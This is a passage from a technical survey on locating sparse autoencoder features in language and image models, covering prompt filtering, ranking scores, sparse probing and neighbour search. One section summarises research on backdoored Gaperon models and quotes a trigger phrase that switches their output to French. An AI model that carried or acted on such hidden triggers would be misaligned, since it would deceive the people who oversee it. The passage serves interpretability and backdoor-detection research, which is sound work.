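| 3 | 3 | 16 | 0.1 |
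| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Positive prompts are much better at filtering out rare features, while negative prompts are much better at filtering out very frequent ones. If 100,000 features each fire on 1% of prompts, three positive prompts leave 0.1 of them on average, while three negative prompts remove only 3% of the features that pass a single positive prompt. A feature that fires on 90% of prompts has a 73% chance of passing three positive prompts but only a 0.1% chance of passing three negative prompts.

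The unwanted features most likely to pass the filter are those with $q = a/(a+b)$. With three prompts of each kind, this worst case is $q = 0.5$, shown in the first column of results. With four positive prompts and one negative, it is $q = 0.8$, and about 8% of such features would pass.

These numbers change if the searcher takes each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at random would fire somewhere in 39% of 50-token prompts, so $q$ would be 0.39 rather than 0.01, and 100,000 such features would leave about 1,400 false survivors instead of 0.1. Real features tend to fire in clusters, which makes the increase smaller, but long prompts still need more filtering than short ones.

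If the searcher reads one token per prompt, sparsity limits the total number of false survivors. The values of $q$ for all the features then add up to the average number of features active on a token, which is under 300 for Sonnet. (The 1,000 frequent features in the table would alone account for 500, so Sonnet's dictionaries can't contain that many frequent features.) With three prompts of each kind, a feature's chance of passing is at most about 0.035 times its $q$. The expected number of false survivors is therefore at most 0.035 × 300, or about 10, however large the dictionary is. For a TopK dictionary with 100 active features per token, it is at most 3 or 4. These bounds assume that the searcher reads typical tokens, but they suggest that few enough features pass by luck to check by hand.

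### Confounds that all the positives share

The calculation assumes that irrelevant features fire independently of how the searcher chose the prompts, but prompts about one concept often have other things in common. Suppose all the positives for "deception" are dialogue from spy novels, and all the negatives come from an encyclopedia. Features for dialogue, fiction and espionage will then fire on the positives and not on the negatives, just as a deception feature would.

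For such a feature, one value of $q$ is not enough. If it fires on a share $q_+$ of the positives and $q_-$ of the negatives, its chance of passing is

$$q_+^{\,a}\,(1-q_-)^{b}$$

A dialogue feature might have $q_+ = 0.99$ and $q_- = 0.01$, in which case it would pass three prompts of each kind 94% of the time and ten of each 82% of the time. Collecting more prompts of the same sort hardly helps. The filter would eliminate a less consistent deception feature before it eliminated the dialogue feature.

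The questions to Sonnet about itself probably have this problem. All four address the listener as "you", and at least two are polite questions that people ask each other every day. The weather question is neither personal nor about anyone's state of mind. The feature for insincere "I'm fine" answers may therefore have survived because it responds to small talk, whoever is being asked. Adding negative prompts that ask a human character the same questions could test this. Features that stayed active on these prompts would concern questions about feelings, while inactive ones would be better candidates for the model's representation of itself.

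Generated prompts can also share a confound, since a language model asked for fifty examples may give them all the same tone, length or opening. A searcher can reduce this problem by varying everything in the positive prompts except the concept, and by writing negative prompts that closely match the positives but lack the concept.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* closely matches its prompts in an experiment on subject–verb agreement. It combines ten sentence templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, all in singular and plural, to make 32,000 prompts. In a sentence beginning "The key near the cabinets", for example, "key" would be the subject and "cabinets" the distractor. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes which verb form is correct, but switching the distractor doesn't. Both edits change one noun, so a feature that merely responds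 to plural nouns reacts to both. The experiment keeps only prompts with the same number of tokens and corresponding words in the same positions. It also uses different templates and words for choosing features and for testing them, so a feature tied to one template should fail the test. This doesn't rule out a confound that all ten templates share.

In images, the negative can come from the same picture as the positive. Baker uses an image-segmentation model to mark which patches of a generated picture belong to the object, such as a horse. The method then chooses how many features to keep by comparing those patches with the rest of the picture. Both sets of patches share a prompt, style and background, so these can't explain a difference between them.

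Negatives from the same input are also risky, because a feature can fire on parts of the input that don't contain the evidence for its concept, as the "Despair" and California features do. In text, a later sentence in the same passage would therefore be a poor negative, and an earlier one would be safer.

### How the negatives set the level of generality

Negative prompts that closely match the positive prompts remove the features for everything the two have in common, including some the searcher may want to keep. The table lists the five strongest features on "The Golden Gate Bridge" and shows which of them each of three negative prompts would probably remove, judging by the features' descriptions.

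| Feature fires on | "The Brooklyn Bridge" | "The Eiffel Tower" | "The kitchen table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Kept, unless it fires weakly | Kept, unless it fires weakly | Kept |
| The word "bridge" | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Phrases with "Golden Gate" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "Bridge" in the names of bridges | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Names of landmarks | Removed | Removed | Kept |

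A negative prompt about another bridge leaves only the features specific to the target bridge. One about another landmark also leaves features for bridges in general, and one about an unrelated object, such as a kitchen table, leaves features for landmarks as well. The picture of Taylor Swift was also unrelated to the bridge, so features for San Francisco and for landmarks survived. A picture of another San Francisco landmark would probably have removed both.

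Positive prompts can filter out features that are too specific. If the prompts are about the Golden Gate Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and London's Tower Bridge, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is filtered out and features for bridges in general remain. Someone looking for a general bridge feature would therefore use several bridges as positives and other landmarks as negatives.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had to decide which alternatives to rule out when they searched for the features behind a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models with harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends in "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another trigger makes it continue in German.

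The positive prompts were English prompts with the trigger attached, and the team read feature activations at the trigger's last token. The negatives included random training text and ordinary requests to translate into French. The team added the translation requests because a feature that fires on the trigger but not on random text might only represent a coming switch to French. They note that a feature that also fires on these requests may represent the target language, translation or following instructions. Like the strict filter, they counted a feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero, but they ranked features by F1 score instead of requiring every prompt to be classified correctly.

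Some features separated triggered prompts from both kinds of negative prompt almost perfectly, but this did not guarantee that they controlled the behaviour. In one set of dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature's F1 score was 0.946 for both the French and the German trigger. The team then used the selected features to steer the model on prompts without a trigger. The best result was a switch of language in 95% of cases for French and 7% for German. The comparison is loose because the best detector and the best steering result can come from different dictionaries in the set. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

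### Negatives that contain the concept

One badly chosen negative prompt can remove the feature being searched for, since the filter discards any feature that fires on it. The search for Sonnet's representation of itself may be an example. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for dialogue and assistants that fires on a wide variety of chat-format prompts, and they suspect it is important to the assistant persona. When they steered it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model called itself "a person who is here to help you".

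This feature isn't among the twelve that passed the weather filter, probably because the weather question is also addressed to an assistant. The negative prompt removed the effect of the chat format, as the team intended, but the format is one of the signals to Sonnet that it is the assistant. A searcher who saw only those twelve would have missed the feature with perhaps the best evidence of a link to the persona.

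Negative prompts for abstract concepts can easily contain the concept by mistake. A passage in which someone tells the truth under pressure may still activate a deception feature, because the person could have lied. Secure code may contain a comment about the vulnerability it avoids. Rerunning the filter with each negative left out in turn can help find these mistakes. If removing one negative brings back a strong candidate whose label fits the concept, that negative probably contains the concept.

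### A strict zero or a threshold

The strict filter treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 40. But Templeton and colleagues don't consider very weak activations especially meaningful. They found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make weak activations more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on similar bridges, so a filter that requires zero activation on negative prompts can wrongly remove it. Suppose its maximum activation is 40, and it fires at 30 on the positive prompt and at 1 on the negative prompt "The Brooklyn Bridge". A rule that counts a feature as active only above 10% of its maximum, here 4, keeps it. The same rule removes an irrelevant feature that fires at 2% of its maximum on every positive prompt.

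There is no principled way to choose a threshold, and a high one can remove a feature that fires weakly on unusual but genuine cases of the concept. The threshold also depends on the recorded maximum, which is unreliable for rare features. Graded scores, such as the difference in averages that *Qwen-Scope* describes, avoid cutoffs, but they need more examples than a filter does, as do classifiers trained on feature activations.

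A relevant feature can also be inactive on a positive prompt. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on the noun should stay active when an adjective is added. In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, typically 20% to 60% of these features switched off. The share grew with the number of adjectives, and often also in later layers. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but the pattern was similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

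Bolik and colleagues also looked at the encoder's output before the threshold is applied, to see whether the adjective was suppressing the lost features. Among lost features that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had values close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of all lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation. An activation of zero on one token at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

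This is a problem for a filter that requires every positive to activate the feature. If a relevant feature has a 20% chance of failing to activate on each positive, independently of the others, it passes three positives 51% of the time and ten positives only 11% of the time. If the chance of failing is 60%, it passes three positives 6% of the time. A concept's main feature may activate more reliably than this, since the experiment counted every feature active on the noun, and the features that stopped activating were slightly harder to interpret than those that stayed active. But adding positives to remove features that pass by chance always risks removing relevant features as well.

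One compromise is to require a feature to fire on only two of three positives. A feature with a 20% chance of not firing on any given positive then passes 90% of the time instead of 51%. With three negatives, the expected number of false survivors rises from 16 to 63 for the 1,000 frequent features, and from 0.1 to 29 for the 100,000 rarer ones. The list is still manageable if the labels are good. Allowing a miss is especially useful for TopK dictionaries, where a lot of other content in a prompt can push the concept's feature out of the top K.

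### Comparison with vectors built from the same examples

Positive and negative prompts can also produce a direction for the concept without any SAE. The usual recipe is to average the model's activations over each set and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{x}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\mathbf{x}(n)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(p)$ is the activation vector at the last token of prompt $p$, and $|P|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of positive and negative prompts. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations while the model runs should push its output towards the concept. If this works as well as steering with a feature, it would be hard to justify training a dictionary of millions of features just for steering.

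Templeton and colleagues compared steering with a feature to steering with $\mathbf{v}$ in seven cases. In each case, steering with the feature worked, and one or two positive and negative examples were enough to find the feature. They built $\mathbf{v}$ from the same examples at the same layer and tuned its strength by hand, increasing it when the output didn't change and decreasing it when the output became nonsense.

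| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The feature and the vector steered about equally well | Gender bias, agreement |
| Only the feature steered usefully | Secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI, making methamphetamine |

The team also tried to interpret such vectors the way they interpret features, by collecting the texts that lie furthest along each one. They couldn't interpret any of the vectors.

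This is probably partly because, with so few examples, $\mathbf{v}$ contains every difference between the prompts, not just the concept. Suppose each activation vector consists of its own wording part of length one, plus a shared concept part of length one if the prompt is positive. If all these parts are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and the concept's direction is 0.58 with one example of each kind, 0.71 with two and 0.98 with fifty. A feature vector doesn't have this problem, because SAE training has already fixed its direction and the examples are needed only to select it. The searcher can also read the candidates' labels and discard those for wording, whereas $\mathbf{v}$ combines wording and concept in a single vector.

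The comparison favours features in several ways. Templeton and colleagues chose only cases where feature steering had already succeeded, so they could not have found a case where only the vector worked. They had found some of the features with positive prompts alone and wrote the matching negative ones afterwards. They judged the outputs by eye and did not search over steering strengths systematically, though they were convinced they had not missed anything interesting from these vectors.

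The team also limits the claim to searches with very few examples. They write that with more examples, vectors built without an SAE may steer a model as well as features do, or better. They expect features to be most valuable for revealing abstractions that nobody would have thought to write prompts for.

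## Ranking features on labelled examples

A strict filter drops a feature that misses one of twenty positive prompts, just as it drops a feature that misses all twenty. With a few dozen or more labelled examples, a searcher can instead score every feature and read the ranked list from the top, so that an occasional miss lowers a feature's rank without removing it.

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with a handful of prompts, but in one case they used a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code. They ran the examples through Sonnet and fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations. A common version of such a classifier computes

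$$\Pr(\text{vulnerable}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i\,a_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the example, $w_i$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Features with large positive weights are the candidates for "vulnerable".

This search led to feature 570621 in the 1M dictionary, which fires on security vulnerabilities. It also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures, which suggests that it isn't tied to the programming style of the dataset. When the team held the feature at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote C code with a buffer overflow. The code reserved one byte too few for a piece of text because the function that measures the text doesn't count the end marker, which the copying function also writes.

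A dataset probably helps here because a vulnerable function and its repaired version can differ by a single character. Most features then fire on both, so three or four prompts would show little about which features distinguish them.

### Sparse probing

A dictionary usually has far more features than a dataset has examples. Given 1,000 examples and a million features, many different sets of weights will separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them rely on irrelevant features. The usual remedy is to allow only a few nonzero weights.

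In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied this approach, called sparse probing, to individual neurons in language models, before SAEs were widely used. They looked for the $k$ neurons that best predict a concept. Setting $k = 1$ finds the single best neuron, and raising $k$ shows how much accuracy additional neurons add.

Finding the best set of features exactly is hard because there are about 537 million ways to choose 8 features from 50. Gurnee and colleagues used two methods, and Baker applies both to SAE features. Both methods first rank features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. Optimal sparse probing then uses a solver that fits a classifier on one set, uses the result to rule out sets that cannot do better, and tries one of those that remain. Adaptive thresholding, which is simpler, fits a classifier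 on the top 64 features, keeps the 32 with the largest weights, fits again, and continues down to one feature.

Refitting matters because a weight depends on which other features are in the classifier. If two features always fire together, the classifier may split the weight between them, so each looks half as important as it would alone. A low weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

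### Scores for single features

Simpler scores treat each feature separately. Let $a_i(p)$ be the strongest activation of feature $i$ anywhere in text $p$, with $P$ and $N$ again the positive and negative texts. The difference of mean activation is

$$M_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_i(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_i(n)$$

Dividing $M_i$ by the standard deviation of the activations within the two groups gives Cohen's $d$, which doesn't depend on a feature's scale. The difference in firing rate ignores strength altogether:

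$$R_i = \frac{|\{p \in P : a_i(p) > 0\}|}{|P|} \;-\; \frac{|\{n \in N : a_i(n) > 0\}|}{|N|}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive text activates the feature more strongly than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i(p) > a_i(n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i(p) = a_i(n)]\Big)$$

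Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

These scores can rank the same features very differently. The table shows four invented features on 100 vulnerable and 100 secure pieces of code.

| Feature | Behaviour | $M$ | Cohen's $d$ | $R$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Fires at 1 on 90 positives and 20 negatives | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
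| X | Fires at 10 on 60 positives and no negatives | 6 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Y | Fires on everything, averaging 50 on positives and 42 on negatives, with a standard deviation of 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Z | Fires at 30 on 5 positives and no negatives | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The difference of means ranks Y first, although Y fires on every piece of code and is probably a frequent feature. The other three scores rank W first and X second. The strict filter would return none of the four.

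Feature Z has perfect specificity but very low sensitivity on this dataset, so it ranks low on most scores. It could still be an excellent feature for one rare kind of vulnerability. To find such features, a searcher can also take the features that fire on at least a few positives and sort them by specificity alone.

Some scores directly reduce the weight of features that activate often. *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery* (Guinot, Riou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a feature's score by $\log(N_{\text{all}}/n_i)$, where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of music clips and $n_i$ is the number that activate the feature. With 10,000 clips, a feature active on half of them gets a factor of about 0.7, and one active on ten clips gets about 6.9.

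The F1 score has a flaw of its own. Feature Y would score 0.67 on the balanced dataset above just by firing on everything. F1 also changes with the share of positives, so scores for a common concept and a rare one aren't comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a calibrated version that reweights the false positives:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

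$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the concept's share of the dataset, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set to 0.001 for every concept. For a concept present in 1% of texts, each false positive therefore counts about ten times.

As with the filter, irrelevant features can score well by chance, and larger dictionaries inflate the best scores because they contain more features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe this inflation in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they match features of image models to human annotations. They correct for it by subtracting the score that the same procedure gives an untrained SAE with random weights. Another safeguard is to rank the features on half of the examples and check the top-ranked ones on the other half.

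### ESSI, step by step

Baker's method, ESSI, combines a ranking with a sparse classifier. It works on SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. The search has four steps.

1. For each of 20 objects, such as horses, the method generates 25 pictures from prompts like "a horse in the jungle". It encodes every patch of every picture with a TopK SAE of 5,120 features.
2. The segmentation model mentioned earlier marks the object. A patch counts as positive if more than half of its pixels belong to the object.
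3. The method ranks the features by comparing the marked regions of this object with the marked regions of the other 19.
4. It looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features that can still tell the object's patches from the rest of the same pictures.

The ranking score comes from *SAeUron* (2025), in which Cywiński and Deja removed concepts from image generators. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ on concept $c$ and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average on the other concepts. The score is

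$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation, which corrects for concepts that activate all features more strongly. Suppose a feature's average activation is 3 on horses and 2 elsewhere, and the totals for all features are 60 and 40. The raw difference is 1, but the feature's share is 5% in both places, so its score is zero. *SAeUron* averages over the whole picture, while Baker averages only over the object so that a feature for grass doesn't score well for horses just because they often stand on it.

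In the fourth step, Baker trains a classifier on all the features and measures its accuracy on pictures held out from training. The method then finds the smallest $k$, up to 64, for which a classifier on the top $k$ features reaches 95% of that accuracy. Binary search finds this $k$ in about six fits, trying 32 first, then 16 if 32 features were enough or 48 if they weren't, and so on. This assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added.

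Accuracy is a lenient standard when the object is small. If a horse fills 10% of the patches and the full classifier is right on 94%, the target is 89.3%. A classifier that always answers "no horse" is right on 90%, so it would pass without any useful feature. Averaging the accuracy on positive patches with the accuracy on negative patches would avoid this.

Baker judged the selected features by their effect on pictures. To remove an object, the method turns its features down or pushes them in the opposite direction. To insert an object, it adds the vectors for that object's features inside the region of another object. The removal score is the average of how often a separate classifier stops recognising the target object and how often it still recognises the others. Leaving every picture unchanged would score about 0.5. The insertion score compares the change in the classifier's score for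 the inserted object with the average change for the other 19. Each method either sets the edit strength automatically, without generating pictures, or uses a removal strength found by generating and scoring many pictures.

| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
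| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| *SAeUron* | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |

*SAeUron* is the best at removal, and ESSI has the highest single insertion score. ESSI's advantage is that it needs less computation. It selects features with about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, about 9,000 times fewer than *SAeUron*'s 250 quadrillion. But ESSI's best results, 0.911 and 2.64, use the searched strength, which takes another 31 quadrillion operations to find. With that search included, ESSI uses only about eight times fewer operations than *SAeUron*.

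The averages also hide large differences between objects. With the searched strength, ESSI scored 1.00 for removing bears but 0.51 for removing humans, barely better than doing nothing. *SAeUron* scored 0.87 for humans with the same dictionary, so the dictionary contained features that would have worked. All four methods have identical automatic insertion scores for frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, which suggests they chose the same features. The choice of method seems to matter mainly for concepts without one obvious feature. These results come from one random seed, and every concept is a visible object that a segmentation model can outline. For a concept such as flattery, people or another model would need to mark the relevant tokens.

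### Choosing features that complement each other

Taking the top few features from a ranking often gives several that fire on mostly the same examples. Suppose a dataset has 100 vulnerable pieces of code. Feature A fires on 50 with buffer overflows, feature B fires on 45 of those 50, and feature C fires on 30 others in which user input can alter a database query. None fires on secure code. A and B rank highest, but together they cover only 50 examples. A and C cover 80, which raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.89.

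Klotz and colleagues find such combinations with a greedy procedure. It picks the feature that best matches the concept, sets aside the positive examples that feature covers, and repeats on the rest until adding another feature no longer improves F1. In experiments on two image models, the combinations consistently matched human annotations better than single features did. Larger dictionaries also produced better matches, but their matched features responded less reliably when the researchers changed only the annotated attribute in a picture.

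### Features that respond to surface words

Labelled examples can share a confound, just as a handful of prompts can. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is for "reasoning features", which other researchers had found by comparing text that reasons step by step with text that doesn't. Written reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so features found this way may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

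Ma and colleagues first repeated the search. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from ordinary web text, cut each to 64 tokens, and ranked features by Cohen's $d$. They kept the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, most of which used Gemma models. In the three main models, the average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features separated the two kinds of text.

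Then, for each feature, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and counted the strongest effect. If a feature represents reasoning, three stray words should not activate it, but between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination fired significantly more after the insertion. That range includes effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2. In the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed large effects, with a $d$ of 0.8 or more.

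The team then examined features that had passed this test, up to 20 per combination. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detected and to find counterexamples. In up to ten rounds, Gemini wrote passages that contained no reasoning but raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum, and reworded real reasoning until the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the team's standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

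A persistent search for counterexamples might also rule out features for simpler concepts, so the zero result is weaker evidence than the insertion results. The original contrast was also loose, because worked mathematics differs from web text in subject and format as well as in reasoning. Closer negatives, such as the same problems with direct answers, would have removed some of the confounds before the ranking, although direct answers would still lack the typical words of written reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast and leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

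Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose reasoning text always moves the activations by 1 along one direction, for a word like "wait", and by a combined length of about 1 along 100 other directions, in proportions that vary between pieces of reasoning. Each of the 100 then gets only about 0.1. If the features are perpendicular and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the L1 penalty lowers every activation by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, so the word's feature survives at 0.8. On average, at most about 5% of the varied part's squared length survives, according to their theorem. They assume that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what is in question, and they present the argument as motivation for the experiments, not as a model of SAE training.

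### Comparing two versions of a model

One way to keep wording out of the contrast is to use the same texts and change the model. The searcher runs each text through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranks features by the average change:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(a_i^{\text{after}}(p) - a_i^{\text{before}}(p)\big)$$

OpenAI selected features this way in its earlier work on models that became misaligned after fine-tuning, before turning to attribution. The method suits cases where someone knows that a model's behaviour has changed but not which concept is responsible.

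Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has its own confounds. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, can change how a model handles all code, so features for programming may rise along with any feature for malice. A control model fine-tuned on secure code would help separate the two. If the dictionary was made for the original model, it may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately, and some of the measured changes would then reflect the poorer fit. If each version of the model writes its own texts, differences in wording can also affect the feature activations.

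### Choosing by label or by labelled data

If a dictionary is already labelled, one could skip these steps and look for the feature whose label names the concept. The best-known test of features chosen with the help of labels had discouraging results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering models. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the labels of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

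A language model wrote examples for each concept. Methods that learn from data received 144 examples, half of them positive. The detection test also had harder negatives, which use a word related to the concept in another sense. For a concept about rivers, one might mention a bank that lends money. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

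The SAEs were not competitive in either test. The simple vector from the previous section, the difference between the average activations of positives and negatives, was among the best detectors. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Templeton and colleagues found that features often steered better than such vectors, but their comparison used one or two examples of each kind instead of 72.

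Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features were poorly chosen. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and compared every feature in two Gemma-2-9B dictionaries with every tag. They counted a feature as present in a post if it fired on more than a certain share of the tokens, and chose the share that gave the highest calibrated F1. They then dropped features with little effect on the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

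Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. So searching with labelled examples can find much better features than searching by feature label. However, this procedure keeps only the best-matching pairs of concepts and features from all possible pairs. Someone searching for one particular concept can't swap it for an easier one, so they should expect worse results on average.

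Wording was an even poorer guide in Guinot and colleagues' work on music search. Their SAEs take as input the embeddings of audio clips, which are vectors from a model that places music and text in one shared space. The standard method looks up a concept such as "violin" by finding the features whose vectors lie closest to the embedding of the word. Small classifiers given only these features detected the concepts in real clips with an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Features close to the word were often not the ones that fired on the music. The team raised the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.80 by searching instead for a small set of features that could jointly rebuild the word's embedding while staying close to typical audio.

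### Why not train a linear probe?

Someone with labelled examples could skip the dictionary and train a linear probe directly on the model's activations, and the evidence favours this for detecting a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. One classifier used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token, and the other used SAE features computed from them. The comparison included conditions that might have favoured SAE features: few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the classifier on SAE features did not outperform the one on activations in any of these settings.

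Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the information that an SAE loses. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that some is missing. Losing information can still make learning easier if what remains is better organised. The tests with few examples were important because they could have revealed this benefit, but they showed no sign of it.

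Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority, although the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

In reply, Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In the tests where SAEs did worse than other methods, the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, such as basketball players. SAEs have done better when the goal is to find the concept, for example when researchers want to learn what makes people click on a headline. A probe trained on click data can predict clicks, but its weights don't show why people click. Ranking labelled features on the same data gives a list of possible reasons, such as surprise or a direct instruction to the reader. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher couldn't have named the concept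 in advance as the answer, though the concept itself may be familiar.

According to this reply, a searcher who only wants a detector should still train a probe, but features are useful for a different task. The scores in this section work for both tasks, since the labels can mark either a concept or an outcome. The search for insecure code falls between the two, because Templeton and colleagues knew the category but not which features would separate it. Surface confounds are a greater risk with unknown concepts because the searcher has no definition to check the answer against. For example, if clicked headlines happen to be shorter, a feature for short sentences may rank first.

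A person can spot this from the feature's label, which a probe doesn't have. Peng and colleagues don't dismiss the use of SAEs for known concepts, and they cite *SAeUron* among increasingly positive results.

A probe can also show how much a feature search has missed. If a probe on the activations detects insecure code with 95% accuracy and the ten best features together reach 80%, the activations contain information that those ten features don't capture. A classifier trained on all the features tests whether the rest of the dictionary captures it. If this classifier also reaches 95%, the missing information is elsewhere in the dictionary, and a longer list of features might recover it. If it stays near 80%, the SAE has probably lost the information or spread it in a way that a linear classifier can't use, and searching further in the same dictionary is unlikely to help.

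## Following nearest neighbours by cosine similarity

Someone who has found one feature for a concept, for instance by reading the features active on a prompt, can use it to look for others without writing more prompts. All the feature vectors in a dictionary lie in the same space, so the searcher can sort them by cosine similarity to the known feature and read the labels of the closest ones. This can reveal features for cases the searcher would not have thought to put in a prompt.

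The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Feature vectors have length one, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product.

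In the toy dictionary, the cosine is 0.6 between A and C, 0.8 between B and C, and 0 between A and B. A search from C therefore returns B and then A. A search from A returns C but not B, which the searcher finds only by searching again from C. In a real dictionary, the searcher lists perhaps the twenty closest features, reads their labels, and repeats the search from those that fit the concept. Each new feature has to fit the original concept, not just the previous feature, because two steps can lead to a feature perpendicular to the first, as they did from A to B.

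The search takes little compute because it uses only the decoder's weights. For a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of 16,384 features with 2,304 numbers each, it takes about 38 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Dead features also have decoder vectors, so they can appear in the list. It makes sense to remove them first, especially when most features are dead, as in Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary.

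### How close counts as close

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.021 for $D$ = 2,304. The largest of $N$ such cosines is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}}$$

If the vectors in a dictionary were random, with $D$ = 2,304 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.11 in one of a million. The dictionary's size would therefore make little difference.

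Real neighbours are much closer than the formula predicts. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.249 between each feature and its closest neighbour, with a standard deviation of 0.105, in a dictionary of about 147,000 features that covers all layers of Gemma 2 2B. The formula predicts 0.10 for a dictionary of that size. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) also finds closest neighbours with cosines well above chance in dictionaries for layer 12 of the same model. Near-duplicates were rare, though in some of these dictionaries between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

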